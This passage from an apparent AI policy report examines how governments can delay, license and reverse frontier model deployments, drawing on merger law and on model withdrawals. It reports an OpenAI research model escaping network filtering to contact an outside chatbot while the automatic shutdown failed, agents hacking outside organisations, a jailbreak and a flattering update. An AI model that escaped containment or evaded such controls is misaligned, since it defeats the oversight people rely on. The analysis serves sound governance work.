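AI companies object that detailed reports could reveal trade secrets. The state acts allow them to redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security and public safety. Companies must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. The acts also exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from public records requests. The Daily Herald reported that Illinois legislators amended the bill to protect proprietary information after hearing concerns from Anthropic and others.

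Confidential reporting answers much of this objection, but only if the government keeps the reports safe from foreign spies. The state acts limit access to officials who are authorised or need to know. Governments could reasonably go further by requesting only the facts officials need to act, such as when a deployment began and what permissions the model has, and not the underlying technical methods.

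A second objection is that disclosure mandates may conflict with the First Amendment, which restricts the US government's power to force companies to speak. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they handled subjects such as hate speech and misinformation. xAI cited both compelled speech and trade secrets when it sued California in December 2025 over a separate law on disclosing training data.

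Courts generally give governments more freedom to require disclosure of plain facts than of opinions on contested subjects. A requirement to report a deployment date or a count of incidents should therefore be easier to defend in court than one to publish a developer's view of how likely its model is to cause a catastrophe. Companies also routinely file confidential facts with regulators. The indicators that Chan and colleagues propose could thus be both legally safer and more useful than the broad risk summaries in the present acts.

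Critics may also dismiss the reports as paperwork without consequences. The Institute for Law & AI finds that California's Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make companies change their behaviour, and that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the three states' approach as the basis of a national standard. OpenAI may sincerely want common rules, but one would also expect it to endorse these rules if they placed little burden on it.

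Reports can still be useful where other laws apply. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which the governor commissioned before SB 53 passed, argues that existing authorities could address some of the risks that incident reports reveal. For example, a report of an AI-run cyberattack could start an ordinary criminal investigation. A report of a lawful but dangerous internal deployment would be much less useful unless the government also had the power to stop the deployment.

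Reporting without such power could even help the developer, because if officials receive a notice and do nothing, the company can later say that they knew and didn't object. Uber treated regulators' inaction as tacit approval, and xAI told Mississippi about its turbines before installing them. A mandate should therefore state that receiving a report is not approval of its contents.

Finally, officials may not understand what they receive. California sends incident reports to an emergency agency, which would need AI specialists to judge them. New York and Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of administering their acts. That money could pay for such specialists, although AI companies can offer much higher salaries. Illinois also requires risk summaries in release reports to be machine-readable, so that others can check them more easily.

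Officials could agree in advance who reads each report, how quickly, and what would make them ask for more. In the earlier illustration, they needed six months to investigate and issue an order. If a report lay unread for two of those months, the developer would gain as much time as if it had filed two months late.

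## Waiting periods and approval before deployment

A standstill rule bans a company from going ahead with a plan until it has notified a regulator and a waiting period has ended, or until the regulator has approved the plan. Officials can learn of a deployment through disclosure, but disclosure doesn't make the developer wait for their answer. American merger law has had a standstill rule since 1976, when Congress concluded that suing companies after they had merged came too late.

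### How merger law came to require waiting

In the 1950s El Paso Natural Gas was the only company piping gas into California from other states. When a smaller firm, Pacific Northwest Pipeline, tried to win a large Californian customer in 1956, El Paso improved its offer to keep the business. By mid-1957 El Paso had bought nearly all of Pacific Northwest's shares. The Justice Department sued that July, but El Paso combined the two companies' assets at the end of 1959, while the case was pending. In 1964 the Supreme Court held that the merger was illegal and ordered a break-up "without delay". In 1967 the Court rejected the proposed break-up plan. The pipeline did not become independent again until 1974, 17 years after the government sued.

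El Paso was an extreme case, but the remedy often failed in others too. The economist Kenneth Elzinga examined 39 mergers that the authorities had successfully challenged and judged the relief inadequate in most of them.

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 moved the government's decision to before the merger. The procedure has four steps:

1. The companies notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department of any deal above a certain size. The basic threshold in 2025 was $126.4 million.
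2. They wait 30 days, or 15 for a cash offer to shareholders. Officials can end the wait early if they see no problem.
3. If officials are worried, they issue a "second request" for documents and data. This normally extends the wait until 30 days after both companies have complied.
4. To block the deal, officials have to persuade a court. If they don't go to court in time, the companies may merge.

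Most deals never reach the third step. In the 2022 financial year, companies reported 3,152 deals and officials issued 47 second requests, about 1.5 percent of the total. The government can still sue after the waiting period ends, because letting it run out doesn't count as approval. The FTC let Facebook buy Instagram in 2012 and sued over it in 2020, but lost in 2025.

The best evidence of the act's effect comes from 2001, when the basic threshold rose from $15 million to $50 million. The change exempted many deals from notification but left the law on harmful mergers as it was. The economist Thomas Wollmann found that investigations of the newly exempt deals fell almost to zero and that mergers between competitors became more common among them. Companies therefore seem to have responded to the chance of an investigation, not just to the prohibition. His study can't separate the effect of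 notification from that of the waiting period, because the exempt deals avoided both.

A company can also break the rule without formally completing a deal. In 2021, before the waiting period had ended, two oil companies, XCL and Verdun, took control of decisions at a competitor they were buying and stopped it from drilling new wells. In January 2025 the three companies agreed to pay $5.6 million, then a record for this kind of breach, over a deal worth about $1.4 billion. Under an AI standstill rule, a developer could similarly start deploying a model early by giving it to a few favoured customers and calling it a test.

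### Illumina and Grail

The American company Illumina is the leading maker of machines that read DNA. In September 2020 it agreed to pay about $8 billion for Grail, which was developing a blood test for many kinds of cancer. Illumina had founded Grail and later spun it off. Grail's rivals needed Illumina's machines, and regulators feared that Illumina would hold them back.

Grail had no sales in Europe, so the deal was too small there for either the EU or its member states to review under their usual rules. The European Commission took the case anyway in April 2021, after France and several other countries referred it. The companies then had to wait for the Commission's decision before closing the deal. The FTC had asked an American court to stop the closing, but withdrew that request in May because the European review already prevented it.

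Illumina closed the deal on 18 August 2021, four weeks into the Commission's in-depth investigation. The Commission prohibited the merger in September 2022, fined Illumina €432 million in July 2023 for closing early, and ordered it to give up Grail that October. The fine was about 10 percent of Illumina's annual turnover, the legal maximum. According to the Commission, Illumina had weighed the risk of a fine against the fee it would owe if the deal fell through, and had considered what it could earn from Grail even if it later had to sell it. This resembles the developer's calculation in the earlier model, where acting first becomes more attractive when waiting is worth little or when the developer would keep its profit after a reversal.

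The FTC also ordered a break-up. In December 2023 a US appeals court supported most of its reasoning but sent the case back on a point of law. Illumina announced that month that it would divest Grail, and did so in June 2024. Ten weeks later, the EU's highest court held that the Commission never had jurisdiction, because national authorities cannot refer a merger that they have no power to review. The Commission then withdrew its decisions, including the fine.

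A standstill rule therefore depends on the regulator's legal authority to enforce it. The Commission detected the deal early, told the companies to wait and imposed the largest fine it could, but neither the instruction nor the fine stood after the court found that the Commission lacked the power to act. The FTC took a similar risk when it relied on another regulator's rule and dropped its own request for an injunction. Illumina still lost Grail, in large part because of the American case, and by then Grail was worth far less than Illumina had paid.

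### The bills before Congress

An American agency that imposed a waiting period on AI models under an old law could end up in the Commission's position. In *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a study of how such rules would fare in court, Mark and Scher think Congress would have to pass a new law. Under the "major questions" doctrine, American courts expect Congress to clearly authorise agency decisions of great economic and political significance. At present the federal government relies on developers' cooperation. An executive order of June 2026 asks them to submit frontier models for a voluntary 30-day review (Bloomberg Government, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

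Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes an earlier binding proposal, a bill that would have kept advanced systems off the market until they met criteria in a programme run by the Department of Energy. The three main bills of late 2026, none of which is law, would instead put a new regulator in the Commerce Department.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to a licence, since it requires approval before a developer can release an advanced model. Independent verification organisations, rather than government staff, would evaluate the models. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had already called "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions.

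Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act also relies on outside verifiers, but Hashim and colleagues consider it the least prescriptive of the three because it has no binding federal safety standards. The original *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), introduced in July, details how outside verification could work. A verifier would need a federal licence and an approved assessment plan. It could lose the licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the original bill, calls it "still a visibility bill at heart", though one with an emergency authority.

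The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) also describes civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The emergency power would start almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start, and a developer could deploy several generations of models before then.

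### Which stage the rule covers

The bills differ most over what happens before release. The MONITOR Act's approval requirement applies to release. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, like California's act, didn't count internal use as deployment. It also excluded access given to outsiders mainly for developing or evaluating the model. But it required large developers to explain in their safety frameworks how they decide whether to use a model internally, which would have made the decision more visible but left it with the company.

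SAFE goes further, because its evaluators would test models before internal as well as external deployment. During development, it would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, make companies set and obey limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the resources used to build them. CAISI could also require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

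A rule that applies only at release does not address several risks. Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* points out that someone could steal a dangerous model while it waits for approval. Other people can also change a model after approval. Researchers have removed a model's safeguards through further training for as little as $200. The think tank wants governments to define which systems are too dangerous to build and to require safety guarantees before development starts.

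But an earlier checkpoint gives officials less to examine. Before training, they can review a developer's plans and computing power, but many of the model's abilities will be known only afterwards. A sensible arrangement might therefore require both notice before a large training run and a test before the company uses the model internally. The American nuclear regulator similarly requires both a construction permit and an operating licence.

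Internal deployment is also harder to police than a merger. The buyer and seller of a company both have to record the change of ownership, and the seller wants to be paid. A developer can give a model access to the company's own computers without involving any outside party. This is the strongest argument for having evaluators on the premises, since a ban on starting early is hard to enforce if nobody outside the company can tell when deployment began.

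### Delay and error

Critics of licensing worry most about delay. A model that helps doctors or finds flaws in software does no good while it is under review, and competitors may overtake it. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how often models are dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that society loses 10 units of benefit during a one-month review, a dangerous release would do 500 units of harm, and the review catches four dangerous models out of five. If one model in 100 is dangerous, the review prevents an expected 4 units of harm and isn't worth the delay. If one in 20 is dangerous, it prevents an expected 20 units, twice the benefit lost.

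This favours the two steps used in merger law, a quick look at every case and a longer investigation of a few. A new version of a familiar model with no new permissions might need only the quick look. Who bears the risk of an error also matters. Officials attract blame for approving something harmful, but few people notice the benefits of a product they wrongly rejected, so a licensing agency may become too cautious. Requiring officials to justify a refusal in court, as American merger law does, counteracts that caution, but it puts the burden of proof on officials, who know less about the model than its developer does.

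A common remedy for delay is a short deadline after which approval is automatic. EU merger law, for example, treats a merger as approved if the Commission misses its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a similar rule for AI, under which CAISI must evaluate a model before release, but the developer may release it if CAISI doesn't finish in time. It concludes that the requirement would bind developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. If CAISI received twelve models in a month and could review only eight, a third would be released without a finished review. Developers could also learn to submit models when the queue was longest.

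Deadlines can affect the quality of decisions even when approval isn't automatic. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has target dates for its drug reviews, and Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. The FDA disputed their data, and the drugs may have differed in ways the study missed, but reviewers with too little time clearly risk making rushed decisions.

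The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act avoids some of these problems. Its waiting period for an in-depth investigation depends on the merging companies handing over what officials ask for, so under a similar rule for AI, a developer couldn't wait it out while withholding test results. And because the end of the waiting period isn't an approval, a developer couldn't cite a missed deadline as proof that its model was safe. Having no automatic release would be safer for the most dangerous class of models, but the government would then have to pay for enough reviewers.

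### Capture by established companies

Licensing can protect the companies that already have licences. They can afford lawyers and testers, and they help to write the rules that newcomers must follow. To spare small companies, the July FRONTIER Act applied its duties for large developers only to those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would have had to be checked by the licensed verifiers. These thresholds reduced the burden on newcomers but, like the state acts, left out a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing. The regulator could raise these thresholds and the one for computing power, but not lower them, even though better algorithms will make smaller training runs more dangerous over time.

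Established companies can also use their influence to weaken a law. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been pitching to Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Developers could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

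Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's draft bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably made it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was. Anthropic called its proposals sensible policies that it had advocated openly since June. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company said it would revise the bill after the criticism. The episode shows why the wording of the grounds for refusal matters as much as the existence of a review. A power to block only "imminent" harm would be of little use against a model whose danger grows as people come to depend on it. The episode doesn't show that Anthropic was acting in bad faith.

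Using government evaluators instead of paid private ones removes one conflict of interest, but there is another if the evaluators hope to work for the companies they inspect. Barring them from such jobs for a few years would help.

### Constitutional limits and developers abroad

Under the First Amendment, courts are wary of prior restraints, which are rules that block speech before it happens. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a licence to publish his encryption program. A federal court agreed that the program was speech, but the case left no binding precedent. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights, and that courts would probably allow an approval system for releases even if it did affect speech. They expect any attempt to classify AI research as secret to face much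 more trouble, because it would restrain publication directly.

A court may decide such a case on procedure. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's system for licensing films and held that a censor must decide quickly, go to court to defend a refusal, and get a prompt ruling. If judges applied the same test to AI models, an open-ended review would be vulnerable to challenge, and a short deadline and a fast appeal would make the law more likely to survive. Mark and Scher see slow administrative procedure as the larger obstacle, because an agency may take so long to write or change a rule that AI has changed by the time the rule takes effect.

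A national rule also can't make a foreign developer wait before using a model in its own country, or before publishing weights that anyone can download. But a foreign company would have to follow American rules to sell to American customers, so opponents go too far when they conclude that licensing would hold back only the companies that obey it. Merger law already works this way in dozens of countries, where foreign companies must notify the government of deals that affect its market. The European rule failed with Illumina and Grail, both American companies, because Grail had too little connection with Europe to give the Commission jurisdiction. An AI law would need to define the required connection in advance, for instance by covering any model that a company offers to users in the country or runs in data centres there.

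## Undoing a deployment and making the threat believable

Few places have a standstill rule for AI, and a developer could ignore one. In either case, the government has to undo the deployment afterward or convince the developer beforehand that it would. How hard this is depends mainly on where the model's weights are and who relies on the model.

### What can be undone

| State of the model | How to stop it | What remains |
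|---|---|---|
| Used only inside the company | The company ends the jobs that run it | The weights, and any research the model has done |
| Offered as a hosted service | The company switches off access, by choice or under an order | The weights, and whatever customers have saved |
| Hosted, with many people and firms relying on it | The same switch, but customers need something to move to | The same, plus pressure to bring the model back |
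| Weights published | Nobody can stop every copy | Every download |

Switching off a model that runs on its developer's own computers can be very quick. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. The software checks the job's permission at its next request for model output and rejects the request if permission has been withdrawn. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, the delay occurs because stored permissions take a moment to update. The software also rejects requests if Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it. The system covers research, and OpenAI has separate procedures for taking down its public services.

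The 35 seconds don't include the time needed to notice a problem and decide to act, and the figure holds only if the switch works. On 20 September 2026, before OpenAI announced Control Room, one of its research models found a gap in the company's network filtering and contacted an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

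A regulator can't press this switch itself and has to order the company to do so. The six months of procedure in the earlier illustration are about 450,000 times as long as 35 seconds, so the delay for a hosted model is almost entirely legal and political.

Stopping a model also doesn't get rid of it. *The Closing Window* rates the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, even if the developer never releases it, because nobody can verify that every copy is gone. Training spreads many copies of the weights across many chips, and developers save intermediate versions. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Even tamper-proof logs wouldn't rule out a hidden copy, since someone could reconstruct the weights from physical signals that the hardware gives off. The developer could do this more easily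 than an outsider, and someone might have taken a copy out of the building before any inspector arrived.

A hidden copy would also be easy to use. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. A government that wanted to be sure nobody was using a forbidden model would have to watch even small clusters of chips.

That is a demanding standard, and it matters most between rival states that don't trust each other. A court dealing with a domestic company can accept a sworn statement that the company has deleted the model, backed by the threat of prosecution for perjury. This may be enough for a model that merely broke privacy law, because a copy the company can't risk selling is worth little. But a model that can do AI research would be valuable even if the company only used it internally, so a sworn statement gives less assurance for these more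 dangerous models.

*The Closing Window* argues that if a developer has shared weights with only a few partners, authorities might still be able to stop the weights from spreading, though they would struggle to confirm that they had succeeded. Once the weights are public, a government can order websites to take the files down and forbid companies to sell services based on them. These measures would keep most legitimate businesses from using the model, but they wouldn't stop a determined criminal from getting it.

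### Why people resist a withdrawal

*The Closing Window* classes society's dependence on AI as difficult, rather than almost impossible, to reverse. As AI spreads through the economy, the armed forces and people's private lives, the immediate drawbacks of restraint become more obvious. Investors who have paid for data centres on the assumption of continued progress will object too.

OpenAI has twice tried to undo a deployment of GPT-4o. In April 2025, it released an update that made the model flatter users excessively. The company began withdrawing the update about three days later, and few people complained because hardly anyone had grown used to it.

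On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, which had been available for 15 months, from ChatGPT. Some users had built their work around GPT-4o and others described it as a friend. They protested so strongly that the chief executive, Sam Altman, promised within about a day to bring it back for paying subscribers. He later said that removing models so suddenly had been a mistake. The users protested even though OpenAI had given them all GPT-5 as a replacement and considered it better.

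The company tried again more gradually. In January 2026 it announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model on a given day. This time the withdrawal went ahead, despite more protests.

The 0.1 percent understates how many people were attached to GPT-4o, because those who didn't pay had lost access months before. Even so, a small minority seems to have been enough to reverse the first withdrawal. A regulator would face a harder task than OpenAI did, because the developer would probably encourage the protests, as Uber did in New York. But a regulator doesn't lose revenue when customers cancel their subscriptions. The two attempts at withdrawal suggest that notice and a working substitute matter more than how many people use a model.

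### Powers that governments have used

Governments have already forced companies to delete AI models or cut off access to them. Times in the table are measured from the launch or the conduct that the government objected to.

| Case | Time to government action | What the government reversed | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, United States | About 3 years 4 months | Models built with users' photos | The company and a replacement model |
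| ChatGPT, Italy | 4 months | Access in Italy, for four weeks | The same model, with new privacy options |
| Grok, three Asian countries | About two weeks | Access, for up to about three weeks | The model, and images already in circulation |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, United States | 3 days | Access for all customers | The weights, and Anthropic's other models |
| OpenAI, California | 4 months | Nothing yet | The models and the service |

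The quickest actions only cut off access. The slowest one that reversed anything, against Everalbum, reached the models themselves.

**Deletion orders.** Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, used customers' photos to develop facial recognition that it sold to other businesses. It misled many customers about when the app would scan faces, and it kept photos from accounts that people had closed. In January 2021 the FTC announced a settlement that imposed no fine but required the company to delete the photos and any models it had developed with them. Everalbum had already closed the app and renamed itself Paravision, and it said its newest model used no data from Ever's users. It could comply easily because it no longer needed the photos or models it had to delete.

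The FTC has since obtained similar orders. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms derived from data it had collected from children without their parents' permission. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete facial recognition models and not to use the technology for surveillance for five years, but it had already stopped using its system in 2020. These companies all settled, so no court decided whether the FTC could have imposed deletion on a company that contested it. None of the orders concerned a general-purpose model that millions of people were using.

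On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It objected that OpenAI had no clear legal basis for training on such data and didn't check users' ages, and it cited a recent leak of users' information. OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT from Italy. Less than two weeks later, the authority published conditions for lifting the order, most due by the end of April. OpenAI added privacy notices, a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and an age check, and restored the service on 28 April.

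The threat from Italy's data protection authority worked partly because the authority had already banned ChatGPT, and partly because OpenAI knew exactly what would end the ban. But OpenAI didn't have to retrain or delete its model. The authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, and OpenAI contested the fine.

It is uncertain how much the block harmed users. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky first estimated that Italian programmers' output on the code-sharing site GitHub halved for two working days, then recovered as people found ways around the block. Their later, larger study found that experienced programmers became less productive at routine tasks, while beginners briefly produced more and better code.

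In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, Malaysia followed the next day, and the Philippines blocked it later that week.

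X had just restricted the tool to paying subscribers. In the week after the first block, X announced that Grok would no longer edit photos of real people to put them in revealing clothes. All three countries restored access after receiving assurances. It is hard to say how much the blocks contributed, because British and Californian authorities opened investigations at the same time. In early February, Reuters journalists could still get Grok to produce such images.

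The American government's action against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was the most drastic and the fastest. On 12 June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an order to cut off both models from all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The models had launched three days earlier, according to *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026).

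The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. It had seen the jailbreak used to find a few minor, known software flaws. Siddiqui (2026), in *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI models*, reports that the company argued competing models such as GPT-5.5 had the same weakness. Anthropic considered the order disproportionate but obeyed it.

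Just Security had stressed that no government could have stopped a general release of Mythos Preview, but the June order shows that officials could at least stretch an existing power to withdraw a model after its release. Export controls are an awkward tool for this because they exist to keep technology from foreigners, and they don't obviously apply to a model that a company uses internally with an all-American staff.

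The order's effect on foreign access was temporary for at least some users. By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Mythos 5, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German article on the Commission's threat to recall models.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July break-in at Hugging Face. The Los Angeles Times reported that the state accuses the company of endangering the public by building AI without adequate safeguards. A court can order a company to change its conduct, and such an order could affect OpenAI far more than a fine under SB 53. But the case may take a long time, as the NAACP's suit against xAI has shown.

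### Europe's unused recall power

The EU has the clearest written power to reverse a deployment. *Article 93* of the AI Act allows the European Commission to request that a provider reduce a model's risks, restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. In EU product law, a withdrawal stops further supply, and a recall also covers products customers already have. A provider that doesn't comply with the Commission's request risks a fine.

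This power took effect on 2 August 2026, and the Commission has not publicly used it. The Commission started by requesting information from providers, and Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August. Cornelißen reports that they went to more than 30 providers, mainly ones that weren't already in informal contact with the AI Office. On 11 September, when a journalist asked about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

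He probably could not have done so in that case. The Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. Withdrawing a model from the market does not affect a copy that was never on it. The Commission could threaten action against a company's commercial models to influence its research, but it would have to show that those models posed a risk or broke a rule.

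The path to a recall is also long. The European Commission's official explanation, *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, calls technical dialogue with providers the "first tool of choice". The Commission may then hold a structured dialogue before it requests any measure, and if the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, compares this to how the EU settles competition cases. Binding promises could achieve as much as Italy's conditions did, but Italy negotiated while ChatGPT was switched off. A provider in a structured dialogue can keep gaining users, which gives it a reason to prolong the talks.

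### What makes a threat of reversal credible

Military threats to undo a fait accompli have rarely worked, and only one of the ten in Onishi's study succeeded. Governments have done better against technology companies, and the cases suggest several reasons.

Regulators can act faster when the law already gives them clear authority. Italy could act within days because European privacy law let its regulator suspend data processing before finishing an investigation, while California has to win in court first. If a power covers only products on the market, or only access by foreigners, a developer can avoid it by keeping a model where the power doesn't apply. The most useful addition to present laws would be an explicit power to suspend internal use. Without it, a court could find that a regulator never had jurisdiction, as happened to the European Commission with Illumina.

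OpenAI's failed shutdown shows that a control can exist on paper and not work when someone needs it. Governments have had even less practice. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) recommend that the US government write response plans for particular AI emergencies, with triggers that activate them, decide in advance which agency is responsible for what, and hold regular drills. In a drill, officials could ask a developer to cut off one region or one function for an hour, and time how long it takes.

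Practice requires staff, and Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the EU's model evaluation unit had 36 people just before its new powers took effect. Christoph cites a recommendation that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. He also notes that the Commission opened a case against X within months under the EU's law on large online platforms. The early cases produced no fines in their first year, but he argues that platforms took the rules more seriously once they saw the Commission using its powers. If he is right, using a power early and in small ways makes the larger threat more believable.

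Undoing a deployment costs more the longer regulators wait. On the earlier illustration's figures, the June order, on day three, would have cost little more than 10. Italy's order, in month 4, would have cost 30, which was still worthwhile against a harm of 50. At Everalbum's 40 months, the cost would have been 210, and the FTC avoided anything like it only because the company had already moved on. Regulators act fastest when they can suspend a model first and hear the arguments afterwards. But they will sometimes suspend a harmless model, as Anthropic believes happened in June, so a fast order should expire unless officials justify it within a few weeks.

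Suppose a developer would lose 100 from a total ban but puts the chance of one at 5 percent. It would lose only 30 from a partial measure, such as a freeze on new customers, but it puts the chance of that at 80 percent. Its expected loss is 5 from the ban and 24 from the freeze, so the threat of a freeze deters it much more.

In Grok's case, the lasting change was a limit on one function. The June order was also partial, since it applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic decided it had to disable both models for everyone to be sure of complying. A regulator can threaten a partial measure convincingly only if the developer can carry it out. Regulators could therefore require developers, before releasing a model, to build in ways to disable particular functions or block access for particular countries or groups of users.

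**Protection for users.** OpenAI's first attempt to withdraw GPT-4o, made without notice, failed. The second succeeded after most users had switched. When Anthropic's customers lost access in June, they could still use its other models. *The Closing Window* recommends that restrictions on AI development let people keep using existing, safer systems, which would reduce the cost of the restrictions and opposition to them. Cornelißen advises software developers to build products that can change AI models through a setting, without being rebuilt. If regulators required this of hospitals and other essential services, regulators could later withdraw a model without shutting those services down.

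In an emergency, there may be no time for notice. A regulator could then stop the dangerous function at once and phase out the rest, or order the developer to restore the previous version, as OpenAI did after an update made ChatGPT too flattering.

The condition that regulators face consequences for not acting has the least support from the cases, because most regulators can let a matter drop without explaining themselves. The Commission has put its reputation at some risk by talking publicly about recalls, but it can easily back down because it spoke of them "in extreme cases". Indonesia and Malaysia may have acted quickly because the victims were visible and the public was angry, but victims of a secret internal deployment might not know they had been harmed.

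A legislature could make it harder for the regulator to do nothing by requiring it to publish, within 30 days of a serious incident, either an order or its reasons for not issuing one. The legislature could also let others act in the regulator's place, as the Clean Air Act let the NAACP do in xAI's case.

### National champions

Sceptics doubt that any government would cripple a company it regards as vital to its economy or defence, whatever powers it has. The xAI case supports them, since the federal government took the company's side in court. Most of the other reversals don't refute this view, because Italy, Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines acted against foreign companies, and Everalbum was small.

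The June order partly answers it. With at most a few hours' notice, the United States withdrew two of the world's most advanced models from Anthropic, one of its own leading developers, over a flaw that the company considered minor. So officials will sometimes act against a national champion, at least when they see a threat to national security. But the models had launched only three days earlier, so few customers could yet depend on them, and the government did not need to destroy Anthropic or even close its business. The same order would have been much harder to give a year after launch.

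Which company is involved also matters. The administration that disabled Anthropic's models defended xAI's turbines. If a developer thinks its political connections will protect it, a general threat won't deter it, however strong the law is. This is a reason to give the decision to an agency or a court with fixed criteria, although a president can pressure an agency, and xAI's case shows how hard a government can press a court.

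Foreign regulators are less attached to American companies, but they also have less power over them, since Italy and the EU can each close only their own market. A company's home government can also retaliate on its behalf. In August 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American firms. Such threats give the European Commission a reason to hesitate over a recall even if it is sure of its legal position.

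A developer that already serves hundreds of millions of people can reasonably doubt that its government will ban its main product. Threats to suspend a new model in its first weeks, remove a dangerous function or bar new customers are much more believable. These threats are the most worth preparing, and each depends on officials finding out early.

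## How deterrence can provoke a rush or a conflict

A threat deters only those who can't act before it takes effect. If a government announces a rule in January but can't enforce it until December, a developer has eleven months to act without penalty, and may use them to release a model it would otherwise have tested for longer. Acting early to escape a coming restriction is called pre-emption. The same logic can lead to violence between states, because a government that expects a rival to get ahead may attack while it still can.

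A developer's incentive to rush a release before a new rule takes effect depends on how much of the cost of compliance it would avoid. Suppose, with invented numbers, that complying would cost a developer $1 million a month, and that rushing to beat the cutoff would lower the model's quality enough to lose the developer $10 million. Rushing would be worthwhile if models released before the cutoff were exempt for 24 months, which would save $24 million, but not if they were exempt for only four months, which would save $4 million.

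### Landowners and the woodpecker

The best evidence of pre-emption comes from the pine forests of North Carolina. The red-cockaded woodpecker, an endangered bird, nests in old pines, and by the 1980s American officials and courts treated damage to its habitat as illegal harm. Owners with suitable trees could log freely until a woodpecker moved in, but could then lose the right to log much of their land. Estimates of the timber income an owner would give up for one colony ranged from $30,000 to $200,000.

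Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, tested whether owners cut their trees early to avoid this. They used data on 1,199 private forest plots surveyed in both 1984 and 1990. They measured a plot's risk of regulation by the number of woodpecker colonies within 5, 10 and 15 miles, because woodpeckers travel up to 15 miles to find a new home. They controlled for the age and species of the trees, the value of the timber, the productivity of the site and the type of owner.

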